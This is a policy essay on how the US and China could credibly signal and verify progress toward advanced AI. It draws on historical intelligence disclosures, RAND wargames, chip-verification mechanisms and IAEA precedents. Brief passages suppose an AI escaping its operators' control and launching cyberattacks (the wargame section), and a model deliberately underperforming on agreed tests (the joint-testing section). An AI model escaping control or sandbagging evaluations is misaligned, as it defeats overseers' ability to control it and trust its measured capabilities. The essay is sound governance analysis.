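The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both explanations to a race for superintelligence and concludes that the commitment problem is the more serious. A state close to superintelligence can promise not to use it against its rivals, but nothing would hold it to that promise once it had the power to ignore them. If that is right, convincing Beijing that America is far ahead could be dangerous, because Beijing might believe it and decide to attack while it still could.

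How serious this is depends on what the leader could do with its lead. Contributors to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) disagree about that. Fearon doubts that AGI would let a country reliably destroy a well-prepared enemy's nuclear weapons in a first strike. The attacker could never test such a complex operation under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or keep its systems off networks. If he is right, a state that fell behind would still have its nuclear deterrent, and so less reason to attack early. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders who think a rival is about to gain the power to disarm them will act on that belief, even if engineers would disagree with it.

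Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which nobody knows how far anyone has got. She argues that a faster and more transparent race could be safer, while Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because it makes developers cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument is a reason for a state to share what it knows with its rival, if the rival will believe it and be calmed by it.

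### The disclosure dilemma

Evidence would persuade a rival better than words, but revealing it can remove the advantage it demonstrates. Fearon gives the example of Japan before its war with Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. Japan's chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, put Japan's chances at about even, provided it attacked at once. If the Russians had shared his view, they might have offered the compromise over Korea and Manchuria that Japan wanted. But they had no reason to believe Japan if it merely claimed to be strong, and explaining how it planned to win would have helped them counter the plan.

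The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this the *disclosure dilemma*. In a 2019 article of that name and in their book *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), they argue that governments often want to reveal intelligence showing that another state is breaking international rules, but stay silent to protect their sources and methods. They studied intelligence about secret nuclear programmes in particular, and found that as the International Atomic Energy Agency became better at protecting what governments gave it, governments shared more and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. A body that can keep secrets is therefore one way to ease the dilemma, though Carnegie and Carson warn that such a body also gives influence to the states that choose what to share.

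Disclosure may expose the source, and it shows the rival which activities to hide. Suppose American analysts discovered a secret Chinese training run from an unusual pattern of electricity use. If Washington told Beijing how it knew, Chinese engineers could use batteries to smooth out the load before the next run. The analysts would then lose track of that project and miss any others they might have found the same way.

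The details that make a claim believable are often the ones that expose its source. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Washington has a source inside a Chinese laboratory. Washington states the month in which the laboratory finished its best unreleased model, and it is right. A bluffer would have guessed correctly one time in six. Beijing should now put the chance of a source at

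0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 1/6) ≈ 0.72.

A second detail, equally hard to guess and independent of the first, raises this to 94 percent. But perhaps only a dozen people knew both details, so Beijing now has a short list of people who may have leaked them.

In an earlier article, *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), Carnegie and Carson give another reason to keep quiet about a violation. Exposing it may convince other countries that the rules are failing and that they should break them too. An announcement that China was close to superintelligence might persuade several governments to start their own crash programmes, even if nobody doubted the evidence and no source was harmed.

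### Four attempts to convince

Governments have sometimes decided that revealing their intelligence was worth the risk:

| Case | What the government revealed | Who was persuaded | What the adversary did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilpatric's speech, 1961 | A comparison of American and Soviet strength, without evidence about Soviet missiles | Moscow, which knew its own numbers | Protested, and sent missiles to Cuba the next year |
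| Cuba, 1962 | Aerial photographs | American allies and much of world opinion | Withdrew the missiles after a blockade and a secret bargain |
| Powell at the UN, 2003 | Satellite photographs, intercepted calls, drawings | Many Americans, but not France, Germany, Russia or China | Denied having the weapons, truthfully |
| Ukraine, 2021–22 | Satellite images, troop numbers, summaries of Russian plans | Britain and several eastern allies, but France and Germany doubted an invasion until late | Denied the plan and invaded |

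On 21 October 1961, Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, told a meeting of business leaders in Virginia that the United States could hit back after a Soviet surprise attack with at least as much force as the Soviets could use in a first strike. He gave figures for American forces and said the Iron Curtain was not so impenetrable that Washington had to take the Kremlin's boasts at face value. Satellite photographs had shown a few weeks earlier that there was no missile gap in the Soviets' favour, but Gilpatric didn't mention satellites, and the government kept the programme officially secret until 1995.

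The speech didn't need photographs as proof, because Khrushchev already knew how few missiles he had. He learned from it that Washington knew too. Roger Hilsman, then head of intelligence at the State Department, later wrote that the government also briefed its allies. It deliberately included some that Soviet spies had penetrated, so that Moscow would hear the same thing from its own agents. A rival may find a message more convincing when it believes it has stolen it than when it receives it openly.

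Moscow's belief did not make it more cautious for long. Many historians think the exposure of Soviet weakness was one reason Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba a few months later. Most of his missiles lacked the range to hit American cities from the Soviet Union, but missiles in Cuba could reach them. This casts some doubt on Kreps's hope that clarity brings stability. If China learned that Washington knew exactly how far behind China was, it might work harder to catch up.

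During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States used its photographs of the missiles to convince other countries, since Khrushchev already knew the missiles were there. President de Gaulle of France accepted Kennedy's word before looking at any of the pictures. Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, displayed them in the Security Council on 25 October 1962 after his Soviet counterpart refused to say whether the missiles existed. Stevenson needed good evidence because in April 1961 he had shown a committee of the UN General Assembly a photograph of a bomber that he believed Cuban defectors had flown, and it turned out to be a CIA aircraft in Cuban markings. Showing the 1962 pictures gave away little about American intelligence gathering, because the Soviets had shot down a U-2 spy plane in 1960 and knew that such flights took place. Analysts had identified the missiles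 partly with manuals supplied by Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, but Stevenson could show the pictures without mentioning the manuals.

Colin Powell, the secretary of state, showed far more evidence in February 2003 but convinced fewer governments. He played recordings of Iraqi officers, which revealed something about American eavesdropping, and showed drawings of mobile weapons laboratories based on claims that the defector Curveball had invented. He also showed satellite pictures of trucks and bunkers that he said Iraq had cleaned up before an inspection. Nine days later, Hans Blix, the chief weapons inspector, told the Security Council that the two pictures of one site had been taken weeks apart and that the movement of munitions there could just as easily have been routine. The pictures were genuine, but the analysts interpreted them as they did because they believed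 Iraq had something to hide.

In the months before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American and British officials released intelligence on Russian plans faster than even experienced observers expected. William Burns, the CIA director, had gone to Moscow in November to tell the Russians privately what Washington knew. Britain named a politician it said Moscow was considering as a future leader in Kyiv, and the United States described a Russian plan to film a fake Ukrainian attack as a pretext for invasion. When a reporter asked for proof of this plan, a State Department spokesman offered only the government's word. Many people doubted it because they remembered Colin Powell's false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003.

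Commercial satellite pictures let anyone see the Russian troops near Ukraine, so the doubters mostly accepted that they were there. French and German officials disagreed with Washington about what Putin would do with them. After the invasion, France's chief of defence staff said that the French services had expected the likely harm to Russia to deter him. The disclosures helped Western governments respond quickly and made Russian pretexts less believable, but they didn't prevent the war. Putin hardly needed persuading that Washington knew his plans, but he went ahead, perhaps because he expected to win quickly or thought the response would be bearable.

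### What carries over to AI

A photograph of a medium-range missile in Cuba was nearly enough to support the whole accusation, because such a missile has few uses, but a photograph of a data centre doesn't show what the chips are doing. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, write that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so even an accurate account of the chips' activity might not show its purpose. Public evidence about a secret AI project would therefore be more like Powell's trucks than Stevenson's missiles. The convincing evidence would probably come from someone inside the laboratory, and the government couldn't separate that person from the evidence as easily as it separated Penkovsky from the photographs.

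Gilpatric's method would work better for AI. If an American official told Beijing that a Chinese company had finished a model in June and was keeping it private, the Chinese government could check this without seeing any evidence. Allies couldn't check the claim, so it would convince only Beijing, and making it would still put the source at some risk. The method also works only when the claim is correct. If Washington mistakenly claimed that China had a secret model, Beijing would learn that American intelligence was poor, or conclude that Washington was preparing an excuse.

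The Ukraine warnings became believable afterwards because everyone could see that what they predicted had happened. An agency could build a similar record in AI by giving Beijing sealed forecasts of when Chinese companies would release their next models and how well those models would score. Beijing would open the forecasts after each release. Several correct forecasts would show that the agency was well informed, and might earn it the reputation for honesty described in Fearon's exception. They would be weaker evidence that it was right about projects whose models are never released.

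The four cases offer little guidance on how to make a promise to slow down believable. Stevenson and Powell had to prove something about the other side, whereas a government making this promise would have to prove something about its own laboratories. Beijing might welcome the evidence, but providing it would expose American companies' secrets, and showing that one data centre was idle wouldn't rule out a training run in another. Inspections might rule that out, if both sides could accept them.

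### The Cyber Surprise exercise

RAND has simulated a crisis in which officials must decide how to act on intelligence they can barely interpret. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a 2026 newsletter account, describes six sessions that RAND ran in 2025. RAND analysts, outside experts and some former senior national-security officials played the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in emergencies.

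In the scenario, American intelligence learns that China has built LING MAO, an AI system that finds and repairs flaws in software. As China begins to use it, American agencies start to lose their long-standing access to Chinese networks, because LING MAO is repairing the flaws they had been using. During the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banks and telecommunications, and others disrupt Taiwan just before a typhoon. The evidence points towards Beijing, but the attacker could also be an AI that has escaped its operators' control, or a third party taking advantage of the confusion.

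Many players wanted to sabotage LING MAO or exploit the remaining access before it disappeared, and some raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it". Sabotage of this kind works best if the rival doesn't know about the access. Telling Beijing what Washington could still see would have made sabotage harder by helping Chinese engineers close the remaining holes.

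However, the argument for disclosure was stronger than usual. Revealing a source that will be gone in a week sacrifices much less than revealing one that might last ten years. If the players expected to lose the access anyway, they could have revealed some of it to convince Beijing that Washington knew about LING MAO and wanted the attacks to stop. They would have had to act quickly, because evidence from a network is harder to update and check once the United States can no longer enter it.

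All three messages would have been hard to send honestly. The players lacked reliable intelligence on LING MAO's capabilities and didn't know how far comparable American models had progressed, so they could neither claim to know the gap nor say that America was far enough ahead to slow down. A warning that China had crossed a line would have been false if China's own AI had escaped. Beijing might not have known who was responsible, and its denial would have sounded the same whether it was lying, telling the truth or mistaken. Predd and colleagues saw this problem in four runs of another scenario, Robot Insurgency, in which players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI acting alone.

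RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces another game, Breakwater, for studying when competitors turn to cyberattacks or force and how their beliefs about AI's timetable affect the risks they will take.

The Cyber Surprise players repeatedly asked for plans that officials could prepare before such a crisis. A disclosure plan could set out which facts about a rival's AI the government would be willing to reveal, which source each fact would endanger, and who would deliver the facts in Beijing. The agencies could also look in advance for public evidence of the same facts, like the commercial satellite pictures of the Russian troops, so that officials could show evidence without exposing a source.

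## Making parts of the judgement checkable

Inspections would let a rival check some of the facts behind a judgement for itself. Chips are physical objects, so a government can declare them and inspectors can count them. Data centres draw electricity through meters, which inspectors could read. Anyone with access to a released model can test it, and two governments could do this together.

The other inputs are much harder to confirm. Both sides can see where researchers publish, but no inspector can measure what a researcher knows. A laboratory could prove that it had an unpublished method only by revealing it, or by letting outsiders watch closely enough to guess it. Inspectors cannot observe a government's intentions, and the government can change them after an inspection.

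Checking compute settles only part of a disagreement about who is ahead, because even a perfect chip count leaves the rival's methods uncertain. But an agreed count would make it harder for either government to exaggerate the other's stock of chips as an excuse to act.

### Declaring and counting chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. They assume both governments want the agreement, but either might spend billions of dollars evading it. They aim to make cheating at least a hundred times slower, which would stretch a 90-day training run to about 25 years.

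The simplest method is a registry. Each government lists its data centres, the AI chips in them and the chips' owners, and updates the list when chips move. Inspectors visit and look for a random sample of the listed chips, and cameras then watch that none leave between visits. If a share *f* of the listed chips is missing and inspectors look for *n* of them, then

chance of finding a gap = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

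If 5 percent of the chips are missing, inspectors who check a sample of 60 will find at least one missing about 95 percent of the time. They would need a sample of about 300 for the same chance if only 1 percent were missing.

Counting the chips in a registry proves that they are where they should be, but not that there are no others. To make a training run on 100,000 chips take a hundred times as long, the registry could miss no more than about 1,000. Zakaria estimated that the chips in China are equivalent to 1.8 million H100s, so a registry that covered 95 percent of them would still miss the equivalent of 90,000. Beijing would also have to list chips that its companies had smuggled in, which would confirm American accusations, so an amnesty would probably have to come first.

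New chips are easier to track, because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking each chip from the plant to the data centre. Computing capacity is growing so quickly that today's untracked chips would become a small share of the total within a few years.

A chip could also report its own position. Servers in known places send it a signal and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light,

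maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2.

If a chip replies to a message within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Its owner can delay the reply but can't speed it up. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, so the method fails if a state extracts the key and uses it to reply from another computer. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that new chips with strong enough security were at least two years away. A separate secure processor, sealed in a case with an existing chip, might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit. Each side would also need to be confident that the other had not built in a back door.

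Intelligence agencies would search for undeclared sites, using human sources, analysis of power grids and hacking. Scher and Thiergart don't want an agreement to depend mainly on this search. A state can hide AI chips among ordinary computers, and several small sites may be able to train a model together. The search is more likely to find sites with more than 50,000 chips.

The 1972 arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union are a useful precedent for giving spies a recognised role. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means" of verification, mainly satellites. A similar promise about AI could cover satellites and public electricity data. It could hardly cover hacking, because a laboratory that finds an intruder can't tell whether the intruder came to check the agreement or to steal the model.

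### Checking what the chips are doing

A data centre's operator can keep a record of its jobs and use it to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and a site has 100,000 chips that each do useful work at 40 percent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A banned run would need about 69 million chip-hours. The site has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, so the operator must account for at least 147 million, or 68 percent. Over a full year the share rises to 92 percent, because a cheater could spread the run across the whole year.

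Inspectors could test the record by rerunning parts of some jobs and comparing the results. This would expose the developer's code and data to whoever controls the computers, so both sides would need a data centre they trust not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Restricting the connections between chips would reveal less. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. A group that serves users at 100,000 tokens a second needs to send only about 400 kilobytes a second, at four bytes a token. Groups that train a model together must exchange corrections to its parameters. For a model with DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one full exchange is about 1.3 terabytes and would take 39 days at 400 kilobytes a second. Developers can compress the corrections or exchange them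 less often, so the limit on link speed would need a wide margin. But inspectors could check the limit without seeing any code, and it probably requires only minor changes to existing equipment.

These checks work best against large pre-training runs, but developers now put much of their computing into post-training. A lot of the material for post-training comes from a model answering questions, which resembles ordinary service to users. The agreement also has to lower its computing limit as training methods become more efficient. If efficiency triples in a year, a run of 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP achieves what previously took 10²⁶ FLOP.

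### Agreed tests and people who talk

If governments wanted to test an unreleased model together, the developer would want to keep the weights secret, and the tester would want to keep the questions secret so that the developer couldn't train on them. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a chip that can run only code both sides have approved. It could keep both the weights and the questions secret and output only the scores. Inspectors could also confirm that the model the developer later deploys is the one that was tested.

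Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions of this soon, but doubted that existing chips would resist an attack by a capable state. Even with perfect security, a test would prove only that the tested model got the reported score. The developer might have made the model underperform, or might have a better one elsewhere. DeepSeek's models have open weights, so the United States and China could test them together without exposing secret weights, much as the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3. American companies keep the weights of their best models private, so China would have less to gain from such tests unless those companies took part.

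Interviews and whistleblowers can reveal things that chips and test scores don't, such as methods and intentions. In August 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over a large store of documents and admitted that it had put biological agents into weapons. Kamel returned to Iraq six months later, and gunmen killed him within days.

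An agreement could give AI engineers a private channel to inspectors and a right to leave the country with their families. China would find this hard to accept, since it already restricts some researchers' travel. American companies would worry that an engineer who reported a violation would also give away trade secrets.

| Method | What it would prove | What it would reveal | Readiness, as Scher and Thiergart judged it in 2024 |
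|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with inspections | The listed chips exist and stay in place | Where the chips are and who owns them | Under a year for the registry, given political will |
| Location reports from chips | Each equipped chip is within a certain area | Its general location | Two years or more |
| Re-running recorded jobs | The record matches the work | Code and data, to the trusted site | Needs a data centre both sides trust |
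| Slow outside connections | The chips can't easily join a large training run | The layout of the site | Minor changes to existing technology |
| Secure joint tests | A particular model got a particular score | The score | Basic versions soon, but perhaps not safe from states |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Many kinds of claim, if the person is truthful | Whatever the person knows | Strong precedents |

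### When reassurance exposes too much

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states keep paying for arms races, when they could negotiate the same outcome and save the money, because an agreement needs monitoring. Monitoring must reveal enough to prove that each side is complying, but the same access can help one side attack the other. An agreement is possible only if one state can safely allow the least monitoring that would reassure the other.

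"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" finds a trade-off between letting inspectors check for weapons and keeping secrets that an enemy could use in an attack. It finds this in the great powers' competition between the world wars, the Cold War and the dispute over Iraq's weapons after 1991. In Iraq, UN inspectors needed to visit sites connected with Saddam's security services. American intelligence reportedly used the inspectors' equipment to eavesdrop on those services, and in December 1998 American and British forces bombed some of their sites. Saddam had weapons programmes to hide for part of that time, but he also had good reason to fear that inspectors would help his enemies find him.

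A chip registry would also serve as a list of targets for sabotage. Scher and Thiergart suggest moving chips into fewer places to make inspection easier, but a government that expects sabotage would prefer to scatter them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage will lead to inspections, but that threat also gives each side a strong reason to refuse them.

Barnett and Scher argue that deterrence by sabotage requires security good enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, but poor enough for rival states to see each other's progress and interfere with it. They suggest that credible promises not to attack, or a share in the benefits of AI, could lead states from this standoff to a verified agreement.

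India and Pakistan have combined a promise of this kind with declarations. Under an agreement signed in 1988, neither may attack the other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992, even through several military crises. Nobody inspects the facilities, so each side learns which sites to avoid bombing but not what goes on inside them. A similar exchange of data-centre addresses would be a modest start, and much easier to agree on than inspections.

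The trade-off also differs between the leader and the follower. The leader's methods are more worth stealing, so it would probably object most to having its jobs re-run, while a follower may fear that a chip count would show how weak it is. Location reports from chips might suit both better than visits because they reveal only the chips' general area.

### A shared judgement about nuclear programmes

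The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) makes the closest thing to a holistic judgement that rivals share. Its inspectors used to concentrate on the nuclear material that states declared, and Iraq passed these inspections while secretly enriching uranium. In 1997 the agency's Board approved an *additional protocol*, under which a state provides more information and admits inspectors to more places. For a state that has both this protocol and a comprehensive inspection agreement, the agency can draw the *broader conclusion* that all of the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities.

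The agency reaches its conclusion in several steps. The state declares its nuclear material, its plants and related work such as research and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors check this declaration with measurements, seals, cameras and cloth wipes that pick up tiny particles of uranium or plutonium. The protocol lets them visit other places, usually at 24 hours' notice. Analysts study scientific papers, trade records and satellite pictures, and other governments can supply information, including intelligence. A team for each state then works out how that state could obtain material for a bomb, and looks for signs in the combined evidence that it is doing so.

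The agency draws the broader conclusion if it finds no indication that the state has diverted declared material and no indication of undeclared material or activities. In recent years it has done so for between 70 and 75 states, a little over half of those eligible. For most of the others it concludes only that the *declared* material remained in peaceful use. The agency keeps to the wording "no indication", which is weaker than proof that nothing is hidden. States benefit from the broader conclusion because they usually get fewer routine inspections after receiving it.

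Over the following years the agency extended this approach to planning inspections in every state. Previously, it had applied much the same checks to the same kind of plant everywhere. Russia objected strongly from 2012, and other states, including Iran, Argentina and Brazil, had doubts. Critics complained that the agency's staff had developed the state-level approach without proper approval from member governments, and that general impressions of countries would replace uniform rules and favour some states over others. Russia also feared that the agency would rely on intelligence which the accused state could neither see nor answer, and which a hostile government might have invented.

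Russia had its own reasons to limit Western influence over the agency and to protect Iran, but it also had grounds to worry about invented intelligence. In March 2003 the agency found that documents the United States had given it about Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were forged. In 2014 the agency's staff promised to plan inspections using technical factors and not political ones, and to assess outside information before using it. The Board took note of this but did not settle every objection. China could make the same complaints more strongly about an American estimate of its AI, because the United States would be both the accuser and the author of the estimate.

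Information from governments can be persuasive when the agency has evidence of its own. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. The agency's samples indicated at least three separations. The United States had satellite images that appeared to show North Koreans disguising a nuclear waste site, and on 22 February 1993 agency officials displayed them to the Board in a closed meeting. Three days later the Board asked North Korea to open two sites within a month, and China did not block the request. The images persuaded governments that distrusted American intelligence, partly because the agency's samples also cast doubt on North Korea's account. North Korea was not persuaded, and in March it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

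A neutral body's judgement can also leave governments divided. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that a building Israel had bombed in Syria in 2007 was "very likely" a nuclear reactor. Its Board voted 17 to 6 to report Syria to the Security Council, with Russia and China voting against.

The precedent has serious limits for AI. The IAEA checks whether a state is breaking a rule, which is a narrower question than how far the state has progressed. A training run leaves nothing like the plutonium particles that inspectors can wipe off a wall. The United States and China are also two of the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, and the agency doesn't judge whether all their nuclear material is in peaceful use. Neither government has ever let a neutral body judge it in this way.

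### Three ways to write the commitment

Suppose a leading state agrees to slow its largest training runs, but warns that it will resume at full speed and stop selling chips to the follower if the follower secretly tries to automate AI research. The follower tries anyway, using 30,000 chips for 90 days at a declared site, or about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its methods are three times as efficient as those known when the two states signed the agreement. The site's records leave 65 million chip-hours unexplained, its staff refuse interviews, and the leader's agencies intercept a message describing the project.

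One option is a measurable trigger, such as any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Here it would fail, because the run stays just under the limit although its effective compute is nearly three times higher. A harmless video generator trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would also have set it off. Because the follower knows the number, it can easily game the trigger, but it also knows exactly how to avoid setting it off, and the leader would find it hard to invent a violation.

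A neutral panel could consider the better methods, the missing chip-hours and the refused interviews. It would have to decide whether to use the intercepted message, which the leader won't show to the follower. The follower can repeat Russia's objection if the panel relies on the message, but the remaining evidence may not be enough without it. The follower could also delay access or pressure the panel's members. Still, it would be more likely to accept a verdict from a panel it had helped choose than one from the leader's own agencies.

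The leader could instead keep the decision for itself but publish indicators that limit when it may act. Suppose it lists four: more than 20 million unexplained chip-hours at one site, refusal of interviews or access for ten days, an undeclared site with over 5,000 chips, and a jointly tested model above an agreed score. It promises to respond only if its agencies are convinced and at least two indicators are present. In this case the first two are present, so the leader can act partly on the message without revealing it. The follower could have avoided the response by explaining the chip-hours or allowing the interviews, and an innocent state could reliably do the same.

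In the earlier calculation about threats, the follower does better to stop only if *a*, the chance of a response to a real project, exceeds *b*, the chance of a mistaken response, by more than 40 points. An opaque national judgement gave 50 and 30 percent. Suppose that a response also requires two indicators, which appear together in 80 percent of real projects and 10 percent of innocent ones, whatever the agencies believe. Then *a* falls to 40 percent and *b* to 3 percent. The difference rises from 20 points to 37, which is still slightly too small.

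But because the indicators prevent most false alarms, the agencies can act on weaker suspicions. If acting on weaker suspicions alone would give 70 and 45 percent, the indicators reduce these to 56 and 4.5 percent. The difference is more than 51 points, so the follower is better off stopping.

| Commitment | Accuracy in this case | Resistance to gaming | Credibility to the follower |
|---|---|---|---|
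| Measurable trigger | Low, since it ignores better methods | Low | High |
| Neutral panel | Fairly high if it gets access and the governments share evidence | Medium | Medium to high |
| National judgement limited by indicators | Fairly high, but the leader can't act on secret evidence alone | Medium, since the follower must keep the indicators from appearing | Medium |

The national judgement limited by indicators looks best for a warning, because it uses secret evidence without requiring the follower to trust it completely. It would also be quicker to set up than a panel. But it does little to make the leader's own promise to slow down credible, because the follower needs evidence about the leader's laboratories. Chip-hour records at the leader's largest sites, or a panel with access to them, would be more convincing.

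### Where the US-China dialogue stands

The United States and China could discuss such arrangements in the dialogue on AI that they set up at their Washington summit in September 2026, where they also agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), differ mainly in that Washington calls the subject "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. Both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, but neither mentions assessing each other's progress.

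The governments also did not specify which incidents would justify using the incident channel or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo, who thinks each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. His example of a likely incident is an autonomous AI agent that breaks into websites in either country. An alert about such a break-in would tell the other side something about what the agent could do, so the channel might reveal capabilities even though that isn't its purpose.

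The plan closest to an agreed evaluation came from Treasury Secretary Bessent on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If each side understood how the other tests models, it could interpret the other's scores better. But sharing results would be a much bigger step than sharing methods, and testing a model together would be bigger still.

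Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). No written statement after the talks included the military understanding (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Inspectors would struggle to do so, because a weapon that waits for human approval can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other.

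UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave 27 November as the date of the next round. It reported that Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng had led the September talks, and that officials were preparing the new round within the two countries' trade consultations. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, Gilad Abiri proposed that the dialogue next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Neither government appears to have published an account of the November round.

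Some Americans value the talks partly as a source of intelligence. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former officials think the talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read this too, which gives them a reason to disclose as little as possible. New American limits on rented chips, announced three days before the Shenzhen meeting, also make chip declarations less attractive to Beijing, because an honest list would show Washington where the limits were failing. *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (CNA, 2026) reports that analysts expect the limits to test the improvement in relations.

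A joint test of a Chinese open-weight model would be easier to arrange than chip declarations. The developer has already published the weights, so the test would expose no new secrets about the model. It would also give the two governments at least one result that both had checked.
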